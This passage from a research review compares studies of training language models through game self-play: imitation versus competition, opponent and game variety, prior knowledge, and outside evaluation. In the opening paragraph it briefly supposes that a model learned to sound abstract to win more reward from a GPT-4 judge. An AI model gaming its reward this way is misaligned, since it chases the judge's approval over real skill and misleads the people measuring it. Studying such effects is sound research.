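With this reward, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from an average of 36.9 to 47.2 on nine tests, while SPIRAL's method reached 41.9 when Feng and colleagues ran it. On the eight tests that both teams used, Feng and colleagues' model averaged 43.3 and their run of SPIRAL 37.5, but Liu and colleagues had reported 44.5 for SPIRAL with the same starting model. The teams' set-ups differed, so it is uncertain how much the judge improves the scores. The model may also have learned to sound abstract to earn more reward from GPT-4, though that alone would not explain its better test scores.

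#### How much competition contributes

Most of the improvement may come from imitating good reasoning, with competition adding little. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B playing 29 families of games against itself. This raised the smaller model's average score on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then added another 2.4 points. Across four starting models, the gain from self-play ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points.

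Games were not essential either, since imitating the same larger model on other reasoning problems raised the average to 60.8 and worked better than imitating games for one of the four models. When Li and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the games and kept only the moves, the average fell to 28.8, well below the model's starting average. The written reasoning therefore seems to matter much more than the moves.

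Liu and colleagues had found that imitating the same larger model worked less well than self-play. The two teams used different tests and training data, which may explain the disagreement.

### What might explain the different outcomes

#### Variety of opponents

Liu and colleagues found that playing only against a random player made the model worse, and that playing against a fixed language model improved its reasoning less than self-play did. Yuan and colleagues trained a tic-tac-toe model against a fixed expert, and it became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model but worse at Connect Four. A poker model trained the same way scored zero in every other game. A changing opponent therefore seems better than a fixed one, but Pink also had a changing opponent.

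How well an agent competes can depend heavily on the opponent it practises against. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a strategy game in which players build armies from several kinds of unit. They left a language model's parameters unchanged and had another model write it a handbook based on its earlier games. GPT-5.6 Luna won 79 per cent of its games against a panel of eight language models after practising against a scripted opponent that built only soldiers, but 29 per cent after practising against one that built only marauders, a different unit. The soldier-only opponent worked best because what the model learned from it was useful against the armies language models tend to build. What an agent learns from a practice opponent may therefore help only if later rivals play in a similar way.

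*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) found no benefit from more varied teachers. After self-play at a card game, agents that had first copied six versions of one algorithm beat agents that had first copied six different teachers. In *GIFT* (2026), a different opponent raised a small model's success at tic-tac-toe from 46 to 75 per cent but had much less effect on general tests, where some scores rose and others fell.

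#### Variety of games

Training on more games helped, though usually not by much. When Liu and colleagues trained on all three games instead of Kuhn Poker alone, the average score on reasoning tests rose from 43.4 to 44.5. The same change raised Feng and colleagues' average from 45.9 to 47.2. Li and colleagues found a larger effect, from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23, using the same number of recorded games. But their models were imitating a teacher at that stage, so the result doesn't show that more games would prevent two competing agents from overfitting to each other.

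Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this by having their models play three unfamiliar games against the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model trained on three games won 72 per cent of its matches on average, and those trained on one game won 68 to 69 per cent. An instruction-trained model with no game training won 66 per cent, so prior knowledge may have contributed more than the choice of training games.

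#### Prior knowledge

Pink and Green had to learn everything from the game, while the language models already knew some mathematics and could reason in words. Competition may have strengthened methods they could already use. Liu and colleagues found that, late in training, models worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics answers. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of mathematics answers. A skill learned in a game, like the possible by-products of courtship display, is useful elsewhere only if other tasks need it.

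Prior knowledge could plausibly explain the difference, but none of these studies trained otherwise identical agents with and without it. Prior knowledge also doesn't always prevent overfitting. In *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), teams run by the language model GPT-4o played copies of themselves in two Minecraft games, learning from notes on earlier rounds. The teams then played test games against scripted opponents. In a mushroom-gathering game, their average result improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 behind after 15 rounds. In a cooking game, where the opponent's choices matter more, the average fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 behind after 20 rounds.

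#### Outside evaluation

All of these studies tested agents on something besides their usual opponent, but none compared training with and without such tests. A test cannot prevent overfitting unless someone acts on the result, for example by keeping the version of Pink from 8,000 games into training. If developers keep choosing agents by the same test, they may end up with agents that do well only on that test.

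Singh tested whether an agent could beat a new opponent at the same game, while the reasoning tests measured whether playing games had improved other skills. A language model could get better at mathematics while becoming too specialised to beat unfamiliar opponents. Researchers could check for this by training a language model on a single game through self-play and regularly testing it on mathematics and against unfamiliar opponents.
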